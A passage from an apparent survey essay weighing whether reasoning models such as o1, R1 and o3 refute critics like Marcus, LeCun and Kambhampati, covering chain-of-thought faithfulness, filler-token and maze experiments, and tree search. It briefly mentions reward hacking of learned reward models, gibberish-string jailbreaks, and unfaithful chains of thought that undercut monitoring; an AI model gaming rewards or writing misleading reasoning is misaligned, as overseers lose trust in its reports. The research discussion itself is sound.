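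One of Marcus's examples was a 2021 competition in which AI systems played NetHack, a dungeon game with a new map every time. A purely symbolic program beat the best neural network entry by three to one. Marcus suspected that the network lost because it could not rely on memorized maps and did not understand the game's objects well enough to play well without them. Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 is evidence against a general version of this explanation, although the ARC games are smaller and more predictable than NetHack.

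Marcus did not consider reinforcement learning as a way to teach language models to reason. He mocked an answer about the benefits of eating socks, apparently written by InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. He used the answer to show that the model was unreliable and did not discuss how OpenAI had trained it.

In February 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1, Marcus claimed in *Five ways in which the last 3 months* that events had borne out his essay. He said that language models had needed new techniques, as he had predicted, and that adding data and computation alone had not led to AGI. He also pointed out that longer reasoning had improved results mainly in areas like coding and mathematics, and that models still invented facts and made reasoning errors. He conceded that he had not foreseen how well a system like Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing research reports,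 might work.

Marcus's claim about pure scaling has held up best. OpenAI released GPT-5 after he wrote, and if Kourabi and Patel are right, the GPT-5 models used the same base model as GPT-4o, so their gains came mostly from later training. The timing of his original warning has held up less well. He suggested in March 2022 that diminishing returns might already be setting in, and GPT-4 appeared a year later. In 2025 he called GPT-4 a huge advance and said he had been agnostic about how many more such advances would follow.

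His claim about new techniques is weaker, because many people on the other side had predicted the same thing. The programmer Jeremy Howard said in December 2023 that almost everyone, including OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, agreed that current language models were not enough and that planning was missing (quoted in Willison, 2023). Patel likewise told Chollet that believers in scaling expected to add reinforcement learning. Marcus differed in predicting that the missing ingredient would be symbolic.

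### Whether R1's reward rules make it neurosymbolic

Marcus argued that this part of his forecast had also come true, citing the "rule-based reward system" that DeepSeek had used to train R1. He counted this as neurosymbolic, a term for systems that combine neural networks with symbolic rules.

These rules are the automatic checks on answers and format that DeepSeek used only during training, so deleting them now would not change R1's output.

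Unlike R1, AlphaGo, which Marcus cited in 2022 as a successful hybrid, relies on tree search during the game. R1 also lacks most of the benefits Marcus expected from a hybrid. He wanted systems that do arithmetic by reliable procedures and that people can inspect or formally verify, but R1 is still a large network whose internal workings are hard to interpret.

Counting reward rules as a symbolic component would also make the term "neurosymbolic" almost meaningless. A developer who trains a spam filter uses a fixed formula to compare its guesses with the correct labels, so the filter would count as neurosymbolic. So would most of the deep learning systems that Marcus criticized in 2022 for leaving symbols out.

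R1's training provides a better argument for part of Marcus's view. It depended on conventional software that checks mathematics and runs code, because learned reward models were too easy to exploit. Symbolic programs therefore helped to create the model's ability. But this supports only a claim about training, whereas Marcus had argued that the finished system would need symbols too.

Marcus's reading fits much better with models that use tools. *Gary Marcus*, a secondary profile in You On AI Field Guide, attributes to him the remark that systems with reasoning steps and tools had "accidentally vindicated neurosymbolic AI". In one of ARC Prize's tests, Astra could run code, and it wrote its own search algorithms and planners for each game. That is a hybrid in the 2022 essay's sense, except that the network wrote the symbolic programs itself. But tools do not explain all the progress, because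 the model that reached gold-medal level on the 2025 olympiad problems used none.

### Marcus in 2026

In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* (spring 2026), Marcus repeated his view that language models "with and without" added reasoning would remain useful but were not a direct route to AGI. He again argued that they are still weak at planning and generalization, citing Apple's study of reasoning models, among others.

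His new evidence came from a team at Tufts University that tested systems on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack one piece at a time. With three blocks, a neurosymbolic system succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the best language-based robot controller. It also solved 78% of trials with four blocks, a version it had not seen before, while the other systems failed. The neurosymbolic system also used far less energy.

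The comparison favors a specialized planner by testing it on the kind of task planners are built for. Marcus partly acknowledged this when he called for a more general system. The losing systems were robot controllers, so the result is weak evidence about reasoning models like o1 or R1. Marcus also wrote that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code seemed "genuinely impressive", though it still made many mistakes and was "obviously not AGI".

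Marcus classifies reasoning models inconsistently. In February 2025, he credited R1's success partly to neurosymbolic methods, but in the same post he treated the latest systems' errors as confirming his warnings about language models. He could defend both statements if he regards R1 as a weak hybrid that still has the flaws of language models. But if he attributes a model's failures to the language model and its successes to the other components, no result could count against his view of language models.

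### LeCun and the "pure" language model

LeCun objected to language models because they produce text without planning it and lack a model of the physical world. His objection was never that neural networks cannot reason with symbols. In a 2022 reply to Marcus in Noema, he and the philosopher Jacob Browning reported that many researchers thought deep learning already did.

At an event in London in April 2024, LeCun said that current systems "produce one word after the other really without thinking and planning". To reason, he said, a model would have to search over possible answers, plan a sequence of actions and predict their effects. He was describing something more elaborate than training a language model to write a longer chain of thought, though he did not rule out adding these abilities to a language model. In Shaastra's *The future of AI is not LLMs* (2024), published a month after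 o1's release, he again called for new architectures that could think in more abstract terms.

*Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) is a conversation in the journal *Daedalus* between LeCun and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google. It describes systems in which a language model writes many candidate answers and a separate neural network picks the best one. LeCun said that these are "no longer pure LLMs" (large language models) and called their method a very primitive form of search.

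That description fits o1's 93% on the AIME, which OpenAI got by selecting among 1,000 attempts at each problem. But o1 scored 74% with a single attempt per problem, and R1 generates just one chain of thought, with no second network to rate it, so R1 is still a pure language model by LeCun's definition.

This is a problem for LeCun's argument, because he also told Manyika that producing answers to new problems by search is "absolutely crucial" and that language models don't do it. If R1 does search, by trying an approach in its chain of thought and then abandoning it for another, then a pure language model can search. Otherwise, competition mathematics does not require search. LeCun could still object that words are a poor medium for search, since he thinks search should take place in an abstract space of continuous values.

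LeCun's account of training is also dated. He said that having experts write answers for a model to learn from becomes extremely expensive, because people can ask an endless variety of questions. RLVR avoids much of that expense when a program can check the answer. LeCun mentioned automatic checks of programs and proofs, but only as a variant of RLHF, and added that a human more often has to judge the output. His objection remains strong for the many questions whose answers can't be checked automatically.

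By late 2025, LeCun's main argument no longer depended on how well language models handle text. In a debate reported by The Decoder, the physicist Adam Brown of Google DeepMind pointed out that models had solved olympiad problems absent from their training data. LeCun granted that language models have superhuman knowledge in text form, but replied that token prediction works because a vocabulary is finite, while a video can continue in endless ways. He also noted that no robot could clear a dinner table, although a four-year-old has taken in only about as much visual data as the largest language models read in training.

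In a lecture on 1 April 2026, LeCun dismissed as "complete BS" the idea that language models would reach human-level intelligence, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He said almost none of the current systems that take actions could predict the results. LeCun has a commercial interest in this question, since AMI Labs had just raised over $1 billion to develop his alternative.

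Astra's results five months later are evidence against the claim about predicting actions, at least in simple digital worlds. For one game in ARC Prize's test with code, the model wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened. But ARC-AGI-3 games are turn-based and have fixed rules, so success there does not refute LeCun's argument about robots and video.

### Whether the goalposts moved

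The table compares each critic's main prediction with what happened and how he later restated his view.

| Critic | Prediction before o1 | Outcome | Restatement | Earlier view of reinforcement learning on a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet | A language model will probably not reach 80% on ARC within a year (June 2024). | The o3 preview scored 75.7% or 87.5%, depending on computation (December 2024). | o3 is a search guided by a language model (December 2024). | Doubted it would be easy, but left the question open |
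| Marcus | Scaling may be near its limits, and progress needs symbolic hybrids (March 2022). | GPT-4 was a large advance. Later gains came from reinforcement learning, and R1 has no symbolic part. | New techniques confirm the essay, and R1's reward rules are neurosymbolic (February 2025). | Ignored it |
| LeCun | Language models write without planning, and reasoning requires search (April 2024). | o1 and R1 solved hard mathematics problems in single chains of thought. | Systems that generate and select answers are "no longer pure LLMs" (2026). | Did not address it directly |

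The critics' best defense is that they were attacking pretraining alone, so the success of a second training stage does not count against them. This defense works fairly well for Chollet. He discussed that second stage before it existed, called its outcome an open question, and said that a larger memory would not be enough. When o3 succeeded, he said publicly that the limitation was gone. However, he made no exception for reinforcement learning in his stricter claim about parametric curves, so his defense of that claim is weaker if o3 was a single network.

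It works less well for Marcus. His 2022 essay recommended hybrids over "deep learning alone", and he used the same phrase in the title of another essay, *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*. RLVR trains a neural network by the usual methods of deep learning, so his criticism covers it. In a later interview with Communications of the ACM, he said the 2022 essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. Scaling was one of its subjects, but this summary leaves out the case against deep learning alone, which R1 challenges.

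The defense also works poorly for LeCun, because he criticized how language models produce text as well as how they learn. He has long argued that errors accumulate when a model writes one token after another, and R1 still writes that way. Saying that some reasoning systems are not pure language models defends his claim only for systems in which a separate component selects the answers. He has not explained why a single chain of thought can do so well.

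None of the three had clearly ruled out what OpenAI did, so the strongest version of Sanfilippo's charge is wrong. The charge comes closest to being true of Marcus, because he reinterpreted R1's training as the hybrid he had asked for. Chollet and LeCun had made broad claims about what neural networks or language models could do. Reasoning models cast doubt on those claims but did not contradict any explicit forecast about reinforcement learning.

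LeCun has since broadened his critique to include reinforcement learning. In a May 2025 interview that Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes, he said only that "just scaling up LLMs" would not produce human-level AI. By December 2025, according to The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), he was listing synthetic data, human instruction after pretraining and "new tweaks on RL" among the methods that would never lead to superintelligence. His position is now easier to test, because a language model that reached superintelligence through more reinforcement learning would contradict it.

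## The view that reasoning models keep the weaknesses of language models

Kambhampati agrees with Sanfilippo that a reasoning model is a language model with more training, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that the models still reach answers in roughly the same way as earlier language models, and that a readable chain of thought is no evidence of reasoning. Mitchell is more cautious about how the models reach answers but shares his doubts about what a chain of thought shows. Researchers have tested those doubts by replacing, corrupting and deleting chains of thought and checking whether the answers change.

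### Kambhampati's retrieval hypothesis

Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that language models perform "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. The training data contains a vast number of worked solutions, and a model given a new problem combines pieces that resemble them. In his view, the chain of thought helps because it changes the context from which the model predicts its answer. He compares it to mumbling to jog one's memory, where related words may work better but don't have to describe how the memory came back.

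Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, express this idea as "prompt augmentation". If $T$ is the problem and $A$ is extra text, then $A$ is useful whenever

$$P(\text{right answer}\mid T,A)>P(\text{right answer}\mid T)$$

This inequality can hold even if $A$ is false or unreadable. Some jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, work by adding strings that look like gibberish. Reinforcement learning might likewise teach a model to write whatever text makes the right answer more likely. The researchers call this proposal speculative.

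RLVR gives the idea some support, because it rewards the model for its answer and not for its steps. Pavel Izmailov, who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning model, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts this training encourages faithful chains of thought, meaning ones that reflect how the model got its answer. Kambhampati and colleagues claim that readers cannot rely on the text, because a model trained on human writing will produce human-sounding reasoning whether or not it computes that way. They do not claim that the text never has meaning.

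They also dismiss R1-Zero's "aha moment", arguing that the model has no internal state that could suddenly change and that the input to its next prediction differs only by one added token. But the network can also use the internal values it computed at earlier tokens, which may hold information that the text does not. The model's design therefore doesn't rule out an insight, although the word "aha" is poor evidence of one.

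Kambhampati also argues that describing each step before giving the solution would be much harder for a language model than guessing the solution. For many problems the reverse is true. Adding two five-digit numbers digit by digit is easier than adding them in one go, and in the STaR study a model that wrote out its steps did better on such sums than one trained to answer directly.

Mitchell accepts that reasoning training makes models more accurate. But she thinks the reasoning text may not reflect what happens inside the model, and that much of it can be removed without loss. She compares the models to AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structures, which is useful although nobody knows which statistical associations it relies on. In her own research, she found that reasoning models can do well on visual analogy puzzles by using "surface-level" shortcuts, so a high score does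 not show that a model reasoned as the test's designers intended.

### Dots in place of reasoning

A chain of thought gives a model written intermediate results and also more computation, because the network runs once for every token. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, separated these two benefits by replacing the chain with a row of dots. They trained a network with 34 million parameters on a puzzle called 3SUM. The network had to decide whether a list contained three numbers whose digits, in every position, add up to a sum ending in zero. For example, 127, 340 and 643 qualify because the digits in each position add up to 10.

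The network was right 100% of the time on lists of 12 groups when it answered after a row of dots, but only 66% of the time, close to guessing, when it had to answer at once. With lists of six, it could learn the task without dots. The dots helped because the network could check a different pair of groups at each one. Because a dot does not record a result, dots would be much less useful for a problem in which each step depends on the result of the last.

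The network also needed special training to use the dots. Half of its examples contained written solutions that split the puzzle into independent parts. When Pfau and colleagues trained it on dots alone, it did no better than it did without them. When they used written solutions with dependent steps instead, the dots did not help in eight of nine runs. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler text on standard tests.

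Larger models have since started to benefit from filler. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports tests in which the prompt included five worked examples with filler. On a task of adding two recalled facts, 50 dots raised the accuracy of DeepSeek's V3 from 21.1% to 24.1%, and 50 counting tokens raised the accuracy of Kimi K2, another large open model, from 27.3% to 35.6%. On a two-step question about the positions of letters, filler raised V3's accuracy from 61% to 70%. Filler placed before the question did not help, presumably because the model did not yet have a question to work on.

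Meaningless text can therefore improve answers, which is consistent with Kambhampati's hypothesis. But the gains in large models are modest and these tasks need only a couple of steps, so the results don't show that dots could replace the thousands of tokens a reasoning model writes on an olympiad problem.

### Training on the wrong search records

In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues in Kambhampati's group tested whether the steps in the training data have to be correct. They used mazes on a 30-by-30 grid because a program can check every step of a solution. The search algorithm A* solved each maze and recorded the cells it explored. The researchers trained three versions of a network with about 380 million parameters, starting from random values, on 500,000 mazes. One version learned only the solution paths. Another saw each maze's search record before the path,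 and the third saw a record from a different maze.

In another experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 mazes with the records written out in English. The table gives the percentage of new mazes that each version solved. All the training mazes were of the standard type, so the other two types, one with long corridors and one with open, cave-like spaces, were unfamiliar to the model.

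| Training data | Small network: standard | Corridors | Caves | Qwen3-8B: standard | Corridors | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 |
| Correct records | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 |
| Swapped records | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 |

The small network learned about as well from swapped records as from correct ones. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then raised the accuracy of the version trained on swapped records to 99.5% on standard mazes, although its search records were still never valid. In a network trained on correct records for another type of maze, GRPO raised accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers that came with a valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. This is good evidence that rewarding answers can improve them without making the written steps more accurate.

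It is less clear why the swapped records helped. Each was still an orderly search of a real maze, so the network may have learned from them how paths through a grid work. The extra tokens may also have given the network more computation, as the dots did in 3SUM. Comparing training sets cannot separate these explanations.

The researchers also mixed correct and swapped records, and accuracy was lower than with either kind alone. They conclude that consistency matters more than meaning. But we would also expect this drop if a network relies on correct records when it can, and cannot distinguish them from swapped ones when the two are mixed.

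The results for Qwen3-8B count against the view that the records' meaning is irrelevant. Valmeekam and colleagues describe them as largely consistent with the small network's, since training on swapped records raised accuracy on standard mazes far above the untrained model's 1.3%. However, training on solutions alone gave higher accuracy than training on swapped records for all three maze types in the table. Correct records also beat swapped ones on all three, by almost 23 percentage points on the corridor mazes. Qwen's pretraining data may have included maze problems, as the researchers point out, but a pretrained model is also a closer match to R1 than a network trained only on mazes.

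Other experiments by the group support its position more clearly. Kambhampati and colleagues describe an experiment in which pretrained Llama and Qwen models, fine-tuned to answer questions, did better when the intermediate steps in their training data were wrong than when they were right. In another study, smaller models learned best from R1's long, meandering chains of thought, even though people rated these the hardest to interpret.

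### How many steps affect the answer

Mitchell's point that much of the text is unnecessary concerns what trained models write. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tested it one step at a time. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, made the model answer immediately, and measured how far its confidence in its original answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. A step's score is the average size of the two effects:

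$$\text{score}=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}|+|\Delta_{\text{changed}}|\big)$$

If changing a step moves the model's confidence by 20 percentage points in one case and 10 in the other, the step scores 0.15. The researchers called steps "decorative" if they scored 0.005 or less. On problems from MATH, decorative steps made up nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nvidia's Nemotron3-Super-120B. Larger models generally wrote fewer decorative steps.

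These percentages probably overstate how much of the text has no effect on the answer. An early step might set up an equation that the model solves ten lines later. If the model has to answer right after that step, it can't yet give the solution, whether the equation is right or wrong, so the step scores close to zero. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss some of the ways a step can matter.

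They also deleted steps from finished chains. Nemotron kept most of its accuracy without the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but lost accuracy quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring ones. Its answers therefore depended on the chain, even though many of the steps were not needed once the chain was finished. The model may still have needed the deleted steps to find the others.

Retraining is a better test of this, because the model has to find a solution without the extra text. The researchers fine-tuned a smaller Nemotron model on 300 shortened chains. Its average output on MATH fell from 732 to 488 tokens while its accuracy stayed at 88%, so about a third of the text was unnecessary on these problems. The paper's abstract describes this as a 66% reduction, but the token counts give 33%.

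The strongest evidence against reading self-correction as reasoning is that a model can fail to use a correct check of its own work. Researchers altered numbers early in a model's chain, and in some cases the model gave a wrong answer based on those numbers even though the chain also contained a correct check. When they adjusted the network's internal values while it processed the check, the model used the check in up to about 51% of such cases.

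Such text can easily mislead people. In an experiment that Kambhampati and colleagues report, participants who saw a model's chain of thought, or a summary of it, were more likely to accept a wrong answer than those who saw only the answer. The researchers recommend checking solutions independently and doubt that monitoring an AI system's chain of thought can make the system safe.

### When the chain of thought matters

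Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, studied how RLVR changes a model's dependence on its own text. They cut each chain off after its first token, then after its second, and so on, and measured how likely the model was to give its final answer at each point. If $p_k$ is that probability after $k$ tokens and $p_T$ is the probability after the full chain, the importance of the chain is

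$$\text{importance}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k,p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probabilities differ. The result is zero if the model was as sure of its answer before it began writing as it was at the end.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 40 kinds of puzzle. Importance fell during training on 19 of them. On 17, it became harder for another model to work out the answer from the chain alone. Many chains turned into vague plans that mentioned the required operations without carrying them out.

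To test whether the text helped, Yu and colleagues trained a second version of the model to answer directly. On puzzles where the chains had ended up both unimportant and unclear, the direct version scored about 5 percentage points higher on average. On the other puzzles, the version that wrote chains scored 18 points higher, so the text went unused mainly on puzzles where the model could do without it.

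This fits the claim that chains of thought matter more on harder problems but does not establish it, because the researchers grouped the puzzles by how much the chains mattered, not by difficulty. The jump in R1-Zero's AIME accuracy when DeepSeek raised the length cap also fits the claim. A direct test would sort problems by difficulty and compare the same model's accuracy with full chains, shortened chains and no chains. None of these experiments ran this test on a large reasoning model.

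RLVR commonly produces idle chains, but they are not a fixed property of language models, since Yu and colleagues also found two ways to prevent them. For eight puzzles on which importance had been close to zero, they fine-tuned the model on explanations written by OpenAI's o3-mini before starting RLVR. With 64 or more explanations, importance reached about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without them, and accuracy rose from about 30% to between 50% and 63%. Adding a reward for importance during RLVR also prevented idle chains, without reducing accuracy.

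No one knows how far these findings apply to the best commercial models. Every researcher who spoke to Quanta Magazine accepted that negative findings, especially on small open models, may not apply to them. Kimi-K2.6 is large, but the maze network and the models that Yu and colleagues trained are tiny by comparison. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw chains of thought, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on those models.

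### What "approximate retrieval" predicts

An unfaithful chain of thought does not show that the model retrieved its answer, because a network could reason internally while writing something unrelated. The 3SUM network did this when it compared pairs of numbers while writing dots. Support for Kambhampati's hypothesis therefore has to come from testing the predictions it makes.

One such prediction is that a model's success depends more on how closely a problem resembles its training data than on how much work the problem takes. An empty grid is trivial for anyone who knows how to search a maze, but when Kambhampati's group gave 100 empty grids to a network trained on mazes, it solved only five (Valmeekam et al.). In many cases it kept writing until it reached its limit of about 32,000 tokens. On familiar mazes it wrote more when the search was longer, which could look like harder thinking.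 These results are what we would expect if the network relied on retrieval, but it had been trained only on mazes, so they are weak evidence about models with broad training.

Kambhampati thinks large models have an "inference horizon", a limit on how many steps they can follow, and that Apple's 2025 puzzle experiments revealed it. Bubeck calls those results wrong and attributes them to a training quirk that he says newer models do not have. Kambhampati accepts that newer models seem to have pushed the horizon further out. But unless he can predict where the horizon will stop, his hypothesis is compatible with almost any score.

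Original mathematics is harder for Kambhampati to explain. In May 2026, a general-purpose OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question, and Bubeck indicated to Quanta Magazine that it did so without proof-checking software. The model could not have retrieved a complete solution, because none existed. Kambhampati responded that "we are in wondrous times" but kept his hypothesis. He could argue that the model combined known techniques.

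That reply weakens the contrast between retrieval and reasoning. Human mathematicians also combine known techniques, and the difficult part is finding a combination in which every step follows. If "approximate retrieval" includes finding such a combination for an unsolved problem, the term no longer explains why the models should fail where a reasoner would succeed. But the proof does not show that the model's text accurately describes how it found the proof. OpenAI released a summary of the chain of thought that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model, so outsiders cannot test which of the original steps mattered.

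Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that an AI system should be able to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not people call that reasoning. A single proof cannot establish this reliability, which requires repeated tests on problems that use the same procedure but differ in length and wording.

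## Whether reasoning models search

A system may solve an unfamiliar problem by search, which means trying possibilities until one works. Chollet and LeCun both cited search as a difference between some reasoning systems and ordinary language models. But people in this debate use the word for four different processes, and a system can do one without the others.

### Four processes on one puzzle

Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, gave reasoning models puzzles such as making 24 from 12, 13, 2 and 8, using each number once. One solution is 8 × (2 + 13 − 12). A solver can pick two numbers, replace them with their result, and repeat until one number remains. With six pairs and four operations, there are 24 possible first moves, then 12 second moves and 4 last moves. The total is 1,152 sequences, even if the solver subtracts and divides each pair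 in only one order.

Reinforcement learning explores during training, when it samples varied attempts at this puzzle and reinforces those that equal 24. Over thousands of puzzles, this amounts to a search for strategies that work, and the search ends before any user asks a question.

In tree search, a program directs the model while it answers. To make 24 from 2, 8, 12 and 13, for example, the program prompts the model for several first moves, such as 12 × 2 = 24 and 2 + 13 = 15, and a scoring model rates each one. A poor scoring model would rate 12 × 2 higher because it gives 24, even though 8 and 13 are still unused. A better one would rate 2 + 13 higher, and the program would then prompt the model for moves from 15, 12 and 8. Subtracting 12 from 15 leaves 3 and 8, whose product is 24. The program stores every branch, so it can return to any of them.

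In repeated sampling, the model writes many complete solutions independently, and a program chooses one by checking the arithmetic, taking the most common answer or using a verifier. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) points out that, in theory, enough samples would find any solution that tree search can. Tree search is more efficient because it can abandon a bad start early and reuse a good one. In an earlier experiment that the paper cites, it was nearly four times as efficient as independent sampling on puzzles of this kind.

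A model can also backtrack within a single chain of thought. It might write 12 + 13 = 25, 25 − 2 = 23 and 23 + 8 = 31, reject the result, and start again with 13 − 12 = 1, 1 + 2 = 3 and 3 × 8 = 24. The failed attempt stays in the text, where the model can read it while writing the next one, and no program stores the branches.

### The argument over o1

Soon after OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, the researcher Nathan Lambert guessed that it ran a search for each user. He proposed in *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, that the model wrote several candidates for each reasoning step and then rated them. If so, OpenAI could get higher scores in its own tests by increasing the number of candidates.

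Lambert had three main reasons. He thought o1-preview was no larger than GPT-4o, yet OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for it, so he suspected that it did hidden work for each token. OpenAI's chart of accuracy against test-time compute seemed to require a way to control that compute. And o1 recovered from its mistakes, which earlier autoregressive models tended not to do.

Lambert also reported evidence against his guess. An OpenAI representative had told developers that o1 was a "model" and "not a system". Lambert thought this might not rule out his guess, since one network could both write the steps and rate them. But he acknowledged that the published chains of thought rambled forward like ordinary text, and that a search that went back and edited earlier text would be harder to run for many users.

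The computer scientist Sasha Rush then set out four candidate mechanisms in a lecture, *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*:

- Guess and check: the model writes whole solutions, and training reinforces the ones that pass a check.
- Process rewards: a learned verifier scores each step.
- Search in the style of AlphaZero: a tree search finds better solutions, and the model learns from them.
- Learning to correct: the model trains on text that contains mistakes and their corrections.

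The lecture helped change Lambert's mind. In December 2024, he argued in Interconnects that "guess and check" and "learning to correct" were enough to explain o1. On this account, all of o1's "search" could have taken place during reinforcement learning, without ever using a search tree.

He described how to draw such a chart from ordinary samples, without a setting that controls compute. A developer has the model answer every exam problem many times, groups the answers by length, and plots the accuracy of each group. If answers of 10,000 tokens are right more often than answers of 2,000, the curve rises with compute even though the model only wrote text in the usual way.

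Lambert's diagram used hypothetical data, so it shows only that OpenAI could have made its chart this way. The method can also mislead because models write more on hard problems, so the long answers may come mostly from problems they tend to get wrong. Lambert therefore specified that each problem needs enough samples. The s1 experiments later gave more direct evidence, because budget forcing deliberately lengthened a single chain of thought and improved AIME accuracy without tree search.

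The price was weak evidence, since a company's prices also depend on demand and competition. DeepSeek's R1 later provided evidence against the argument about self-correction. In DeepSeek's comparison, R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME with one chain per problem and o1 scored 79.2%, so results like o1's do not require a search program. This doesn't prove how o1 works, but it fits statements by OpenAI's staff, including McAleese's description of o1 as a language model trained by reinforcement learning.

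### Why DeepSeek dropped tree search

DeepSeek tried two of Rush's four candidates, process rewards and tree search, while developing R1, and gave up on both. *DeepSeek-R1* describes three problems with process reward models. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, judging whether a step is right is hard, because automatic labels may be unreliable and human labels are too slow to collect at scale. Third, a learned reward model encourages reward hacking, and retraining it takes more compute. DeepSeek still found these models useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but thought the benefit too small to justify the extra compute in large-scale training.

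To try tree search, the researchers prompted the model to mark its reasoning steps with tags. They then looked for answers using Monte Carlo tree search, guided by a value model that scored partial solutions. This kind of search repeatedly extends the most promising branches and updates its estimates of them. The researchers trained both models on the results and planned to repeat the cycle, as AlphaGo's developers had done.

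This plan failed because there were too many possible texts to search. The puzzle about 24 has 1,152 sequences of moves, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ different texts of only ten tokens. DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each branch, but the model then got stuck on solutions that were better than similar ones but not the best. The value model was also hard to train well, and a search guided by poor scores produces poor training data. DeepSeek found that tree search could improve answers when a good value model was already available, but did not find that it could keep improving the language model.

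DeepSeek warned that its failed attempts at methods such as tree search, made while developing R1, did not prove those methods unworkable. *DeepSearch* (2025) later built Monte Carlo tree search into reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It treated every 256 tokens as one move, so a solution within the 16,384-token limit takes at most 64 moves. Longer moves made the tree narrower and less likely to contain a right answer. R1 was trained without tree search and *DeepSearch* used it in training, but both finished models can answer without it.

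### What the extra o3 samples bought

The best-known evidence for search while answering comes from the o3 preview, which ARC Prize tested at OpenAI's direction with 6 and then 1,024 samples per puzzle. On the semi-private puzzles, the larger run used about 170 times as many tokens and about 171 times as many samples, which suggests that the additional samples account for essentially all of the additional computation. Each sample averaged about 56,000 tokens in both runs. If o3 had used the larger budget to search more deeply within each attempt, its samples should have been longer. On the public puzzles they were shorter, averaging about 23,000 tokens in the larger run and 46,000 in the smaller. The larger semi-private run took only about 11 times as long per puzzle, so OpenAI must have generated many samples at once.

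ARC Prize did not report how OpenAI turned 1,024 samples into an answer. OpenAI could have taken a majority vote, because answers to ARC puzzles are grids that a program can compare. Choosing among samples by any method is a search outside the model. Some later products also run several attempts in parallel and combine them, so their scores reflect the whole system, and a single attempt by the same model may do worse.

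Repeated sampling can't replace a long chain of thought. DeepSeek tested models on 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024. GPT-4o solved 24.7% of them with answers averaging 711 tokens, and a majority vote over 16 answers barely helped. R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 tokens, fewer than GPT-4o's 16 answers combined. But R1's chains also get stuck on wrong approaches, and voting among several raised its AIME score from 79.8% to 86.7%.

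### Search written out as text

Researchers had shown before o1 that a language model could learn to backtrack from ordinary next-token training. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, used Countdown, a version of the 24 puzzle with varying targets. They had conventional search programs solve puzzles and record every move, including the failures, as text. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives a small example in this format, in which the program has to make 10 from 2, 3 and 5:

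1. It multiplies 2 by 5 to get 10, but the 3 is still unused. Adding it gives 13 and subtracting it gives 7, so the program goes back to the start.
2. It multiplies 2 by 3 to get 6. Combining that with 5 gives 11 or 1, and the program goes back again.
3. It adds 2 and 3 to get 5, and 5 + 5 = 10.

Gandhi and colleagues trained a network with 250 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 such records, only about 57% of which reached the target. They trained a second network on the direct solutions alone. On new sets of numbers, the first network solved 51.27% of puzzles and the second solved 25.73%.

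This network had to track the remaining numbers and do the arithmetic itself, and it made about two arithmetic errors per record. The states it visited overlapped with those of any single search strategy in its training data by at most 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it was not simply copying one of the 12 strategies. After further training with STaR and another reinforcement learning method, the models solved 36% of previously unsolved puzzles, including some that none of the original programs could solve.

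In maze experiments by Kambhampati's group, a network trained on search records from other mazes did about as well as one trained on the matching records, so the search it wrote out may not have produced its answers. This doubt is weaker for Countdown, a number puzzle, because Gandhi and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved only if the correct path appeared in the written search.

Xiang and colleagues want to extend this approach to mathematics. They argue that textbooks print finished proofs and leave out the failed attempts that led to them. One problem from the 2011 olympiad can be solved in a few sentences, yet only a handful of more than 600 contestants found the solution. They propose to run tree searches on hard problems, write out the searches as text, including the dead ends, train a model on that text, and then apply reinforcement learning.

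Such data is expensive to produce. One experiment ran a tree search with Gemini 1.5 Pro on a problem the model had solved in 8 of 128 direct attempts. The search scored each partial solution by having the model finish it 128 times and counting the successes. A single tree used up to 20 million tokens and cost about $100.

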